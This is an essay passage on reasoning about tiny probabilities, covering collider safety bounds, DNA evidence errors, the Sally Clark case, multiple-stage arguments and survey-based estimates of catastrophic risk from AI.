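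That is only about ten times the chance that two given random identifiers match, but the identifier figure deserves more trust because engineers design the generators and can test them. The bound on vacuum decay depends on how many heavy nuclei cosmic rays contain at the relevant energies, and nobody had directly measured the heaviest nuclei at those energies. It also depends on what we can infer from our own survival, since nobody would be here to observe that the universe had been destroyed.

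Strangelets are harder to rule out in this way because those made by cosmic rays would move faster than those made in a collider. Two collider beams meet head-on with equal energy, so whatever they make can be almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, the products fly on at nearly the speed of light. A fast strangelet would probably break up against other nuclei before it could stop and start to grow. The Moon might therefore have survived cosmic rays even if a slow strangelet from a collider could destroy the Earth.

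Jaffe and colleagues made assumptions about how many strangelets would survive on the Moon, and then worked out what its continued existence implied for RHIC. The answer depended on which natural collisions they counted:

| Collisions on the Moon's surface | Upper bound on the chance of disaster over RHIC's lifetime |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at an older accelerator's energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at an older accelerator's energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
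| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 |

The bound for the collisions most like RHIC's is 1, which excludes nothing. The reviewers favoured the strictest bound because they thought that strangelets would form more easily at low energies and that iron was a good enough substitute for gold. Both judgements are reasonable, but they change the result by a factor of 50 billion.

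Dar and colleagues avoided the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in space. A few of these collisions are nearly head-on, so any strangelets they made would be slow and would drift in the gas from which stars form. A strangelet inside a star would consume it in an explosion resembling a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. From this, Dar and colleagues calculated that RHIC had a chance of less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of making a dangerous strangelet, and concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

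This argument had a gap too. A strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decay long before the gas around it became a star. In space it would decay harmlessly, but at RHIC it would have time to reach solid matter and start growing. Jaffe and colleagues thought this contrived, but they admitted that no purely empirical limit was fully satisfactory and relied on theory instead.

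### Kent's criticism

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Adrian Kent (2003) objected to how both groups presented their bounds, though he thought there were good arguments that the real risk was small or zero. Unlike an estimate, a bound gives the highest risk compatible with the evidence, and the true risk may be anywhere below it. People who rely on a bound alone should therefore ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high.

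Over the ten years RHIC was due to run, the bound from supernovae came to 2 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplying this by a world population of six billion gives 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that RHIC would have received political approval if people had known it would kill exactly 120 members of the public. Álvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists who had calculated the bound, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the two numbers.

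The claim about 500 million years was a mistake. If the risk were as high as the bound allows, RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet on average in that time, so the chance of making at least one would be about 63%.

The first version of the Brookhaven review contained a worse mistake. It described a bound of about one in 10,000 on the chance of disaster as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". In a note added in 2015, Kent guesses how this happened. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, then on the reviewers' figures cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would be e^(−10,000), so small that the matter seems settled. But if RHIC's chance of disaster were one in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made only one such strangelet on average, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. So the Moon's survival,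 though overwhelming evidence against near-certain disaster, is almost no evidence against a one-in-10,000 chance.

After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven reviewers removed their reassuring remarks about the bounds and said they were not deciding what level of risk was acceptable. Kent considered this an adequate scientific response. He was more troubled by how RHIC had been approved. As he understood it, the American government had approved it partly because of the original version of the review, and he knew of no attempt to get approval again. *The Black Hole Case* adds that the press, which had lost interest once the reports came out, did not return to the subject.

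Kent anticipated part of the later formula in his 2000 paper *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. He warned that even a one-in-a-million probability of error is "far from negligible" when the subject is a global catastrophe.

### Black holes at the LHC

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, revived the question of whether particle collisions could create black holes. According to general relativity, gravity between two colliding particles is far too weak to make one. But some theories add extra dimensions of space, which would make gravity much stronger at tiny distances, and in some of these the LHC could produce microscopic black holes.

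CERN's 2003 safety report relied on Hawking radiation, through which a small black hole should lose its energy and disappear almost at once. Physicists broadly agreed that this happens, but nobody had observed it, and two of them had already proposed using colliders to test it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts how the reasons for thinking the LHC safe kept changing, and calls the 1999 assurances "substantially mistaken". It adds that this does not make the machine dangerous.

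CERN commissioned another review before the LHC started. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy had struck the Earth since it formed. That is about 100,000 times as many collisions as the LHC was meant to produce. Across the visible universe, cosmic-ray collisions had been equivalent to about 10³¹ LHC programmes.

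Speed was again the weak point, since a black hole made by a cosmic ray might move fast enough to pass straight through the Earth. The review therefore drew on a much longer analysis, *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008). The analysis has three main arguments, and the second and third each assume that the reasoning before them has failed.

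The first argument is that microscopic black holes decay. Hawking's theory predicts this, and so does the more general quantum mechanical principle that an object will decay unless a conservation law prevents it. If particles can combine to make a black hole, no conservation law should stop it from turning back into particles.

Suppose this is wrong and the black holes are stable. Most would begin with an electric charge, because the quarks that made them have one. Matter slows charged objects, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped any charged black holes made by cosmic rays, and both have survived. The danger remains only if the black holes can lose their charge without emitting Hawking radiation, which would be odd because the two processes rely on much the same physics.

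Suppose this odd combination does occur, and the black holes are both stable and neutral. How fast they grow depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions change the strength of gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would need longer than the remaining life of the solar system to grow dangerous. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense and can stop even neutral black holes. Astronomers know that such stars last a billion years or more. The two ranges overlap, so every possible distance is in at least one of them. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars, so errors in these assumptions would tend to exaggerate the danger.

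This work applies to a particular machine. When physicists proposed a collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, Sokolov and Pshirkov had to repeat the analysis and add new ways stars might be exposed to black holes (*Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, 2016).

### The formula applied to colliders

Ord and colleagues begin with the supernova argument for RHIC, which takes about 30 steps. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. They say this "would easily overshadow" the stated risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. But the formula multiplies that 0.3% by the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and the product exceeds the stated risk only if that chance is above about one in 1.5 million. Their conclusion may well be right, but a high rate of error alone doesn't establish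 it.

For the LHC they work backwards from a tolerable loss. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths as the price of the experiment, a figure they chose only for illustration. The overall probability of disaster must then be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, and so must the error term:

P(X | not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

"Probing the Improbable" grants the safety report a chance of only one in 10,000 of being seriously flawed. The probability of disaster given a flaw must then be at most 0.15%. The paper says that nobody has much idea what that probability is, so it would be "overly bold" to put it so low without an argument. It concludes that the safety report should not be the final word on the LHC, and that further work should include experts from outside physics.

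They thought one in 10,000 was generous because the safety case for RHIC had contained a real flaw. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the physicists' argument had ignored how our own survival affects the evidence. The corrected calculation still put the risk at less than 10⁻¹² per year, so the conclusion that the collider was safe did not change.

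### DNA and the laboratory

Forensic laboratories face the same problem, and they handle enough cases to learn from their mistakes. When a laboratory reports that a suspect's DNA matches a trace from a crime scene, it usually gives a random match probability, the chance that an unrelated person would have the same profile. For a full profile, this is often one in a billion or less. The figure assumes that the laboratory tested the right samples and read them correctly.

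William Thompson, Franco Taroni and Colin Aitken set out the effect of laboratory error in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* in 2003. If *r* is the random match probability and *f* is the chance that the laboratory reports a match between profiles that really differ, the chance of a reported match with an innocent person is:

*r* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

Suppose *r* is one in a billion and *f*, for illustration, is one in a thousand. The total is then almost exactly one in a thousand. The reported match is still strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds that the suspect left the trace by about 1,000, but the random match probability alone would multiply them by a billion. If the police had no other evidence and found the suspect by searching a database of 10,000 people, this difference could decide the case.

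In 2011 British police charged Adam Scott, a man from Exeter, with a rape in Manchester because a laboratory had found his DNA in a sample from the victim. He had never been to Manchester, and he spent months in custody before prosecutors dropped the case. The laboratory had reused a plastic tray that still held some of his DNA from an unrelated case. However small the random match probability was, the police could not have detected the error from it, because the DNA really was his.

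Staff at the Netherlands Forensic Institute published their error records for 2008 to 2012. Contamination and human error were the most common causes of laboratory failures, and the institute caught most contamination before it sent out a report. They also argued that an average error rate doesn't settle any particular case, because the court needs the chance of an undetected error in the specific test used. The same applies to Ord and colleagues' retraction rates. An average for all papers is a reasonable starting point, but readers should adjust it when they know how thoroughly people have checked a particular paper.

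Retesting can also reduce the chance of a false match, from one in a thousand to one in a million if a second laboratory tests a fresh part of the original sample and makes independent mistakes at the same rate. Retesting the contaminated material in Scott's case would only have repeated the error.

### Uncertainty in both directions

An obvious objection is that a flaw could just as well mean that the report *overestimated* the risk. Rearranging the formula shows when this would matter:

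P(X) − P(X | A) = P(not A) × [P(X | not A) − P(X | A)]

The overall probability is higher than the stated one only if catastrophe is more likely when the argument is flawed than when it is sound. Ord and colleagues agree that this is not always so, but they argue that when the stated probability is close to zero, practically any other value is higher.

By the same reasoning, doubt about an argument lowers a stated probability close to 1, whether the argument predicts safety or disaster. Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010) gives the example of a forecasting model that puts the incumbent's chance of winning an election above 999,999,999 in a billion. A reader who knows nothing else about the race should be much less confident than that, because election models fail more often than once in a billion times.

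A flaw in an argument doesn't always mean that the probability could take "practically any value". A reader who finds a hole in a proof that something is impossible may still think it impossible for other reasons. A flaw can also leave the probability almost unchanged. A Powerball ticket has about one chance in 292 million of winning the jackpot if the draw is fair. Perhaps there is one chance in a thousand that somebody has rigged it. But a buyer with no link to the cheats has no reason to think they favoured this ticket over any other, so its chance in a rigged draw is still about one in 292 million, and so is its overall chance. A flaw matters more with random identifiers, because a faulty generator tends to repeat itself, which makes a collision far more likely.

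### Whether any argument could reassure

Ord and colleagues argue that more work can reduce the probability of error, though never to zero. Suppose two arguments for safety each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million. At some point the remaining risk is small enough, given the stakes, to make the experiment acceptable.

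"Probing the Improbable" praises Giddings and Mangano for using more than one argument, including one from the stars that still works if black holes turn out not to decay. The benefit depends on how independent the arguments are. If the second fails half the time when the first does, adding it only halves the chance that the whole case fails. Kent raised this problem in a footnote about RHIC. Some physicists had suggested to him that theory and the cosmic-ray bounds might be reassuring together even if neither was enough alone. He noted that the bounds also relied on theoretical assumptions, so a mistake in the theory might have undermined both.

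Other checks can lower the chance of a flaw. Outsiders can repeat the calculations, and where a theory also predicts smaller, more common accidents, people can compare the prediction with what happens. Ord and colleagues also favour the physicist Francesco Calogero's suggestion that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries its hardest to show that there is a danger. CERN's reviews fell short of this. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, John Ellis, who worked on the reviews, told *Physics World* in 2010 that there had been no scientific reason for them and that they were a "foregone conclusion". He may have been right about the physics, but a reviewer who is sure of the answer is less likely to find a mistake.

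The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Ord and colleagues suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take reports at face value. In their example, the overall probability would then be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. Even a reader who strongly doubts their method should raise the report's figure a hundredfold.

### The pencilet

When the security writer Bruce Schneier posted the paper's abstract on his blog, as *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a reader named Rob Adams replied with the theory that all matter would prefer to be pencil, and that if somebody drops a pencil fast enough, the whole universe will turn into pencil. Physicists would call this nonsense. But suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that their arguments are wrong, and a one-in-ten chance that Adams's theory is true if they are.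 The probability of disaster is then one in 100,000. Adams said the expected deaths would be in the millions, but his figures give 60,000 for a population of six billion, which is still a large number.

Ord and colleagues anticipate something like this in their paper. They reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two dangers cancel out. This answers a vague worry about pencils, but it doesn't quite answer Adams, because he invented a mechanism that makes dropping the pencil more dangerous than not dropping it.

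A better answer is that he has no grounds for the one in ten. If the true ground state of matter is a pencil, then it isn't a spoon or a teapot. These theories exclude one another, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Anyone can invent a million equally well-supported theories of this kind, and each must then have a probability of at most one in a million, even if every physicist is wrong. Physicists could also be wrong in many ways that don't give matter a hidden tendency to become any particular object.

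The same demand applies to colliders. Another commenter, Randall, imagined publishing a paper to show that a pink unicorn will not impale him. Even if one paper in 10,000 is wrong, his chance of being impaled is lower than one in 10,000, because a flaw in the paper would leave his other reasons for feeling safe, such as the fact that nobody has ever seen a unicorn.

Strangelets and microscopic black holes have more support than pencilets. Physicists proposed strange matter and extra dimensions for reasons unrelated to disaster, and some of the theories predicted that the LHC would make black holes. But the dangerous versions needed further properties that hardly anyone had independent reasons to expect, such as a negative charge in strangelets or stability in black holes. The known mistakes in this debate also gave little reason to think disaster more likely. Kent's own article overstated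 one of the Brookhaven bounds by a factor of two, but his 2015 correction made no material difference to his argument. An estimate of the probability of disaster given a flaw should account for minor mistakes like this one as well as the rare mistake that would leave the Earth in danger.

I think this makes a figure well below 0.15% reasonable for the LHC, but that figure is a judgement about physics and does not follow from the formula.

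As another commenter on Schneier's blog observed, a theory's being wrong makes the event more likely only if some reasonable rival theory gives the event a higher probability, and nobody can know that without working through the rivals.

Carlo Graziani, in the same discussion, doubted that this could be done for dangers nobody has observed. He argued that even a few asteroid impacts or earthquakes limit what an analyst can believe, while a calculation about speculative physics ends with as much uncertainty as it began with. That seems too pessimistic about colliders, since the observed survival of white dwarfs excludes a range of dangerous black holes. His objection is fair, though, for any error term whose two factors are both guesses.

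## Tiny numbers made by multiplying

Many of the tiny probabilities in this subject come from multiplication, which can produce them even when none of the numbers being multiplied is small. The chance that two given identifiers match is the product of 122 halves, one for each random bit. Similarly, a fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row with probability 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million, and 40 times in a row with probability 1/2⁴⁰, which is less than one in a trillion.

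Now suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the coin has two heads. The chance of *n* heads in a row is then 0.001 + 0.999 × (1/2)ⁿ.

| Heads in a row | If the coin is certainly fair | If it may have two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 31 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 506 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.05 million | 1 in 999 |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 |

The value in the last column hardly changes after the first dozen or so tosses. The formula for flawed arguments applies here again, and the assumption that might be wrong is that the coin is fair.

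The general rule for two events is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). If A and B are independent, P(B | A) equals P(B), so one can multiply their separate probabilities. One can't do this with the suspicious coin, because its tosses aren't independent. After seeing 19 heads in a row, one should think the coin almost certainly has two heads and give the twentieth toss a 99.9% chance of heads rather than 50%.

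The second problem is a common cause, one fact that affects all the outcomes together. In January 2009 a flock of geese stopped both engines of an airliner that had just left New York, and the pilots landed it on the Hudson River. If each engine fails on one flight in 100,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in 10 billion. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that also stops the other engine, both fail on about one flight in 10 million, a thousand times as often. Measuring each engine's reliability more precisely would not reveal the common cause.

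### Chau's argument from scale

Brian Chau's essay in From the New World starts from an intuition that he rejects. Many people think that if bad events of some kind have happened before, a vastly larger one without precedent must have at least a 1% or 5% chance. He thinks this explains why some people doubt every particular story about AI catastrophe and still put the overall risk at a few percent. His argument runs roughly as follows, with the third step left implicit:

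1. In small systems, unlikely outcomes tend to keep some minimum probability, such as 1%.
2. In large systems, even very complex ones, probabilities are often close to 0 or 1.
3. History and technology are large systems.
4. The best evidence about extreme events in them is economic history, where every scientific or industrial revolution has met diminishing returns long before anything like superintelligence.
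5. So it can be reasonable to put the chance of AI catastrophe far below 1%.

Chau illustrates the second step with coins, which are too simple to persuade many people. His other example, random graphs, is much better. Imagine a million towns, and for each pair of towns decide at random whether to build a road. Is there a tour that visits every town exactly once and ends where it began? Mathematicians call such a tour a Hamiltonian cycle, and nobody knows a method that can quickly answer the question for every map. Yet for random maps the answer is almost completely predictable. If the average town has ln *n* + ln ln *n* + *c* roads, where *n* is the number of towns and ln is the natural logarithm, the chance of a tour approaches e^(−e^(−*c*)) as *n* grows. For a million towns, that gives approximately:

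| Average roads per town | Chance that a tour exists |
|---|---|
| 13.4 | 2 in a billion |
| 16.4 | 37% |
| 19.4 | 95% |
| 23.4 | 99.9% |

Ehud Friedgut and Gil Kalai proved in 1996 that a sharp threshold like the one for tours exists for every property that adding roads cannot destroy and that does not depend on which town is which.

This refutes the idea that every outcome of a complicated system must have at least a 1% chance. Chau claims only that it should make people less attached to that intuition, not that it proves anything about the real world. But people can use the table only if they know how many roads there are. Someone who is 95% sure that the average is 13.4, but thinks it might be 23.4, should give a tour a chance of about 5%. Similarly, if every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, the chance of 20 heads in a row is 1 in 21, and the chance of 40 is 1 in 41.

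Scale can also push a probability towards 1. The coins illustrate catastrophe well if many things have to go wrong together. But if one failure is enough, and each of 100,000 independent systems has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing, disaster is 99.995% likely. Anyone who applies this mathematics to history or technology first has to say what corresponds to the coins or roads, show that these are close to independent, establish whether the outcome needs all of them or just one, and find out which side of the threshold the world is on. Chau doesn't do this for AI. His historical premise is a separate argument, and it rests on a small number of revolutions that influenced one another. It also concerns how far progress goes, so it counts against catastrophe only to the extent that catastrophe requires superintelligence.

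According to Chau, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda replies that a large system is effectively a small one, because whoever is estimating the probability relies on a single line of thought, which might be mistaken. Nanda compares this with his own atheism, which he holds firmly, though he would not put the chance of changing his mind after long deliberation as low as 10⁻²⁰.

Chau replies that evidence has its own scale of strength. A well-supported pattern can be wrong, but overturning it takes contrary evidence or a definite flaw in the method, and he says his critics never supply either. He also thinks Nanda's argument suits metaphysical questions, such as Pascal's wager on the existence of God, better than questions about machine learning. He suspects that people who apply it to AI have theological motives.

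The first answer is partly right, since a large body of evidence does make a mistake less likely. But more evidence of the same kind can't always reveal a mistake in how people interpret it, and, as with the coin, someone can think a mistake is possible without being able to say what it is. The second answer is about the motives of Chau's opponents and doesn't address the reply. Nanda's point is a good reason not to give a probability of 10⁻²⁰, but it doesn't support a minimum of 1%.

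One reader of the essay defended the low percentages differently, by giving a small probability to each of several specific scenarios, such as a badly trained agent or a deliberately destructive one, and adding them up to get a few percent. The reader also wondered whether those small probabilities came from good arguments or only from a reluctance to write zero. That seems to be the right question, but it can't be answered with examples about coins or graphs.

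### One in 73 million

In November 1999 a jury at Chester Crown Court convicted Sally Clark, an English solicitor, of smothering her two baby sons. Watkins's editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, *Conviction by mathematical error?*, reports that the jurors split 10 to 2 and that the forensic evidence was conflicting. Roy Meadow, a paediatrician, testified for the prosecution that the chance of two cot deaths (sudden infant deaths that doctors cannot explain) in a family like Clark's was one in 73 million. A study had put the chance of one cot death in a similar family at one in 8,543, and squaring that gives about one in 73 million.

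Squaring is correct only if a first death doesn't change the chance of a second. But brothers share genes, a home and parents, and any of these could put both at risk. As the Law Gazette's *Odds boost for Clark* reports, the Royal Statistical Society said that the assumption of independence needed to be justified with data. The Society would not accept the figure even as a rough guide. Its *RSS Statement regarding statistical issues in the Sally Clark case* (2001) warned that the error was probably very large and made the deaths look more incriminating than they were.

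Meadow also gave the jury a comparison, which the Open University's *Expert evidence and forensic science in the courtroom* describes. He likened the two deaths to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National, a famous horse race, and winning four years running. Four races in four different years are nearly independent, so the comparison takes for granted exactly what was in doubt. (It also works out at one in 43 million.)

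If a first cot death makes a second ten times as likely, the chance of two is still only one in 7.3 million. Treating that figure as the chance of innocence would be the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses P(evidence | innocence) with P(innocence | evidence). Watkins gives a DNA case in which the chance of a random match was one in 20 million. This meant that the defendant or either of two unknown people in the United Kingdom could have committed the crime, so with no other evidence, the defendant would have had about a two-in-three chance of being innocent.

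Two cot deaths in one family are very rare, but so are two murders of infants by their mother, and the jury needed to know which was rarer. Ray Hill, a mathematician whose objections to the figure appear in Times Higher Education's *Acquittal was just a chance in 73 million*, later estimated that double cot deaths outnumber double infant murders by about nine to one. Those odds would be a starting point, which the medical evidence could shift either way. In a case described by UnHerd (2024), judges overturned a man's conviction because of the same confusion about DNA evidence, and a second jury found him guilty again.

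The philosopher Neven Sesardic disputes the statisticians' account of the case and argues that their advice was problematic at all three steps. Murders in a family are not independent either, since a parent who has killed one child may be far more likely to kill another. Anyone comparing the two explanations therefore cannot simply square the probability of a single death under either one.

Clark lost her first appeal in 2000. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions in 2003, mainly because a prosecution pathologist had not disclosed test results that pointed to an infection in the second baby. The judges also criticised the statistic.

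### Two thousand enzymes

In *Evolution from Space* (1981), the astronomer Fred Hoyle and Chandra Wickramasinghe calculated a far smaller probability. They considered enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living cells. They estimated that a random string of amino acids, the units that make up proteins, had about one chance in 10²⁰ of being a given working enzyme. Life uses around 2,000 enzymes, and multiplying the chances for all of them gives one chance in a number with 40,000 zeros. They concluded that life could not have started by chance on Earth. Hoyle compared the idea that it did to a tornado sweeping through a junkyard and assembling a Boeing 747.

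The multiplication is correct, but it gives the chance of getting all 2,000 enzymes in a single random draw, which is not how biologists think they arose. Natural selection preserves useful changes, and later changes build on them. Someone who throws 100 dice at once has about one chance in 10⁷⁸ of getting all sixes. If they set aside each six and throw the rest again, they need only about 29 rounds on average. The example shows that the same result can be practically impossible under one process and routine under another, though it makes evolution look too easy, because evolution has no target and sometimes loses a useful change.

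Hoyle and Wickramasinghe also treated the enzymes as independent. Many enzymes resemble one another because a cell copied a gene by accident and the two copies then changed in different ways. One enzyme that arose by chance can therefore lead to dozens more, much as one two-headed coin can produce dozens of heads.

The argument is stronger when applied to the origin of life. Natural selection needs something that already copies itself, so it can't explain the first replicator, and nobody knows how likely its appearance was. But the first replicator would not have needed 2,000 modern enzymes, and the laws of chemistry make some combinations of molecules much more common than others. A useful estimate would have to start from a particular chemical route. Counting arguments about the goals of AI systems, discussed later, raise a similar doubt about whether anything like a random draw takes place.

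### Chains of steps

Most forecasts involve far fewer than 2,000 factors, but even a short chain can produce a small number. Six steps with a 50% chance each multiply to 1.6%.

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, from the early "free-for-all" to the "endgame" at the party convention. He gave Trump at best an even chance at each stage, and put the overall chance at 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures, he then had a 25% chance of passing the last two. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that prediction markets gave him 75%, and he went on to win the nomination.

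Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used this example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to argue that people should give up the method. Arbital describes three common mistakes. The probability of each step should assume that all the earlier steps have happened, but people find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned by then. A candidate who has survived four stages that were expected to eliminate him is probably stronger than people thought. Forecasters also forget that some steps can be skipped, as Trump skipped the convention fight. Finally, people are reluctant to assign probabilities as high as 95%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into more steps.

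These errors can be large. If the first of six steps has a 50% chance of success and each later one has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance that all six succeed is 16%, ten times the original figure. Adding a second route with a 10% chance of working when the first route fails raises the total to about 25%.

Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2016) defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* after Yudkowsky called his estimate for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps and had looked for other routes to success without finding a serious one. He admitted that his first version had so many "other" categories that it implied a 75% chance of failure for other reasons. He added that businesses routinely use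 chains of steps to estimate how many website visitors will buy something, and that their estimates are fairly good.

Kaufman is right about the mathematics. P(A and B and C) always equals P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B), so multiplying the right probabilities gives the right answer. A business can estimate those probabilities by counting how many of last month's visitors went from each page to the next. But someone forecasting a single event has to imagine each conditional probability, which people do badly.

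A writer can just as easily make the opposite mistake and inflate a probability by listing ways an event could happen, *any one* of which would be enough, instead of steps that must *all* happen. Ten independent ways with a 10% chance each make the event 65% likely. Each figure again looks modest, and a motivated writer can always add more.

### Bates and the average of many worlds

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, used a chain of steps to argue that the risk from out-of-control AI is lower than most people who worry about it believe. His model came from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a catastrophe requires six things to happen. For example, safe systems must be much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones, and an unsafe system must gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Bates asked 42 people for their probabilities, assuming somebody builds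 human-level AI. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe, but Bates's headline figure is 1.6%, and he says the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

The difference arises because he treats disagreement among the answers as uncertainty about the true value of each step. When every step has to happen, one low value makes the whole product low, so most combinations give a low risk.

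A two-step example from the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* shows how this works and what is wrong with the headline. Suppose each step is equally likely to have a true probability of 3% or 33%. There are then four equally likely worlds, with risks of 0.09%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 10.89%. The risk is below 1% in three of them, as Bates would predict. But someone who doesn't know which world they are in should take the ordinary average of the four risks, 3.24%. The geometric mean, found by multiplying the four numbers and taking the fourth root, is 0.99%.

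Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, and one reader showed that it can't be the overall probability of catastrophe. By Bates's own results, there was a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk was above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.66%, to the overall probability. Bates replied that the geometric mean was probably the right summary for his purpose, though he accepted that this was debatable. He cared more about the spread, because people should act differently in low-risk and high-risk worlds. He gave the example of buying a house that has a 50% yearly chance of fire if a bad electrician wired it and a 1% chance if he didn't. The owner should find out who did the wiring before buying expensive insurance.

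That is good advice, but an owner who can't find out still needs the ordinary average. Geometric means are easier to justify for a different task, combining several forecasters' opinions about one event. The reader agreed that which mean does better there is an empirical question.

The 18.7% figure has its own problem, because multiplying averages assumes that people's answers to the six questions are unrelated. If one respondent says 90% at every step and another says 30%, their overall estimates are 53% and 0.07%, which average 27%. Raising their average answer of 60% to the sixth power gives under 5%. A person's general optimism or pessimism is a common cause of all six answers, like the second head on the coin. In Bates's survey, people who gave their overall estimate directly averaged 23.2%, somewhat above the product.

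Another reader objected to the chain itself, arguing that many respondents probably gave middling answers or didn't condition enough on the earlier steps, and that the model left out other routes to disaster. The reader also thought a survey built on a list of alternative routes would produce far higher numbers and be just as unreliable. Bates agreed that the chance of *something* bad happening because of AI was substantially higher than 1.6%.

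### Layers of survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, build their chain from the ways humanity might be saved. They describe four. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or humanity could ban the research that would make it so (a cultural plateau). If extremely powerful systems do emerge, their goals might keep them from destroying us (alignment), or people might detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Each percentage below is the chance that a layer works if the earlier ones have failed:

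| Imagined forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times smaller than the pessimist's, although their estimates differ by only a factor of nine at each layer. Cappelen and his colleagues think the difficulties facing every layer rule out the strong optimist's figures, and that the risk is at least 5%. To get a risk below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must put the chance that alignment or oversight will work at more than 75%. This calculation helps identify what an optimist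 is committed to, but it doesn't show that the commitment is wrong.

They say that a lot in their model depends on whether the weaknesses of the layers are independent. Grossi accepts the formula, which already uses conditional probabilities, but argues that a person who knows nothing about the layers shouldn't give each of them 50%. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if alignment has succeeded. If half the possible methods of oversight depend on alignment, oversight has a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed, and the risk of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If a third of the methods depend on alignment and another third on a successful ban, the risk rises to 10.4%.

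These corrections depend on dividing the methods into equally likely groups, a principle that Grossi admits is controversial. Someone who had already allowed for alignment failing when they chose 50% would have nothing to correct. Grossi's point that *trying* one layer can weaken another is more convincing. A ban that cuts research funding and then fails might leave people with outdated methods of oversight. He compares this to nuclear power, where accidents slowed the development of reactors that might have been safer.

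Grossi then considers ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. Adding one unknown layer with a 50% chance of working halves the moderate optimist's risk to 3.1%, and adding four such layers lowers it to 0.39%. Nobody knows how many to add, so he doubts that any particular number or range is justified.

The philosopher Leonard Dung draws a milder conclusion from the same gap. Because a list of survival stories may leave some out, he treats the resulting estimate as an upper bound on the risk. A list of steps to disaster, such as Carlsmith's, may leave out other routes and so gives a lower bound. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that the missing stories matter much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away. The comparison seems generous, because people have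 seen many friends miss parties but have no similar experience to draw on when listing survival stories. Both bounds hold only if the numbers in the chain are about right.

Multiplication can make survival look just as unlikely as disaster, depending on whether the safeguards are alternatives or are all required. With six independent safeguards that each have a 50% chance of working, the chance of disaster is 1.6% if any one is enough to save humanity, but the chance of *survival* is 1.6% if all six are needed.

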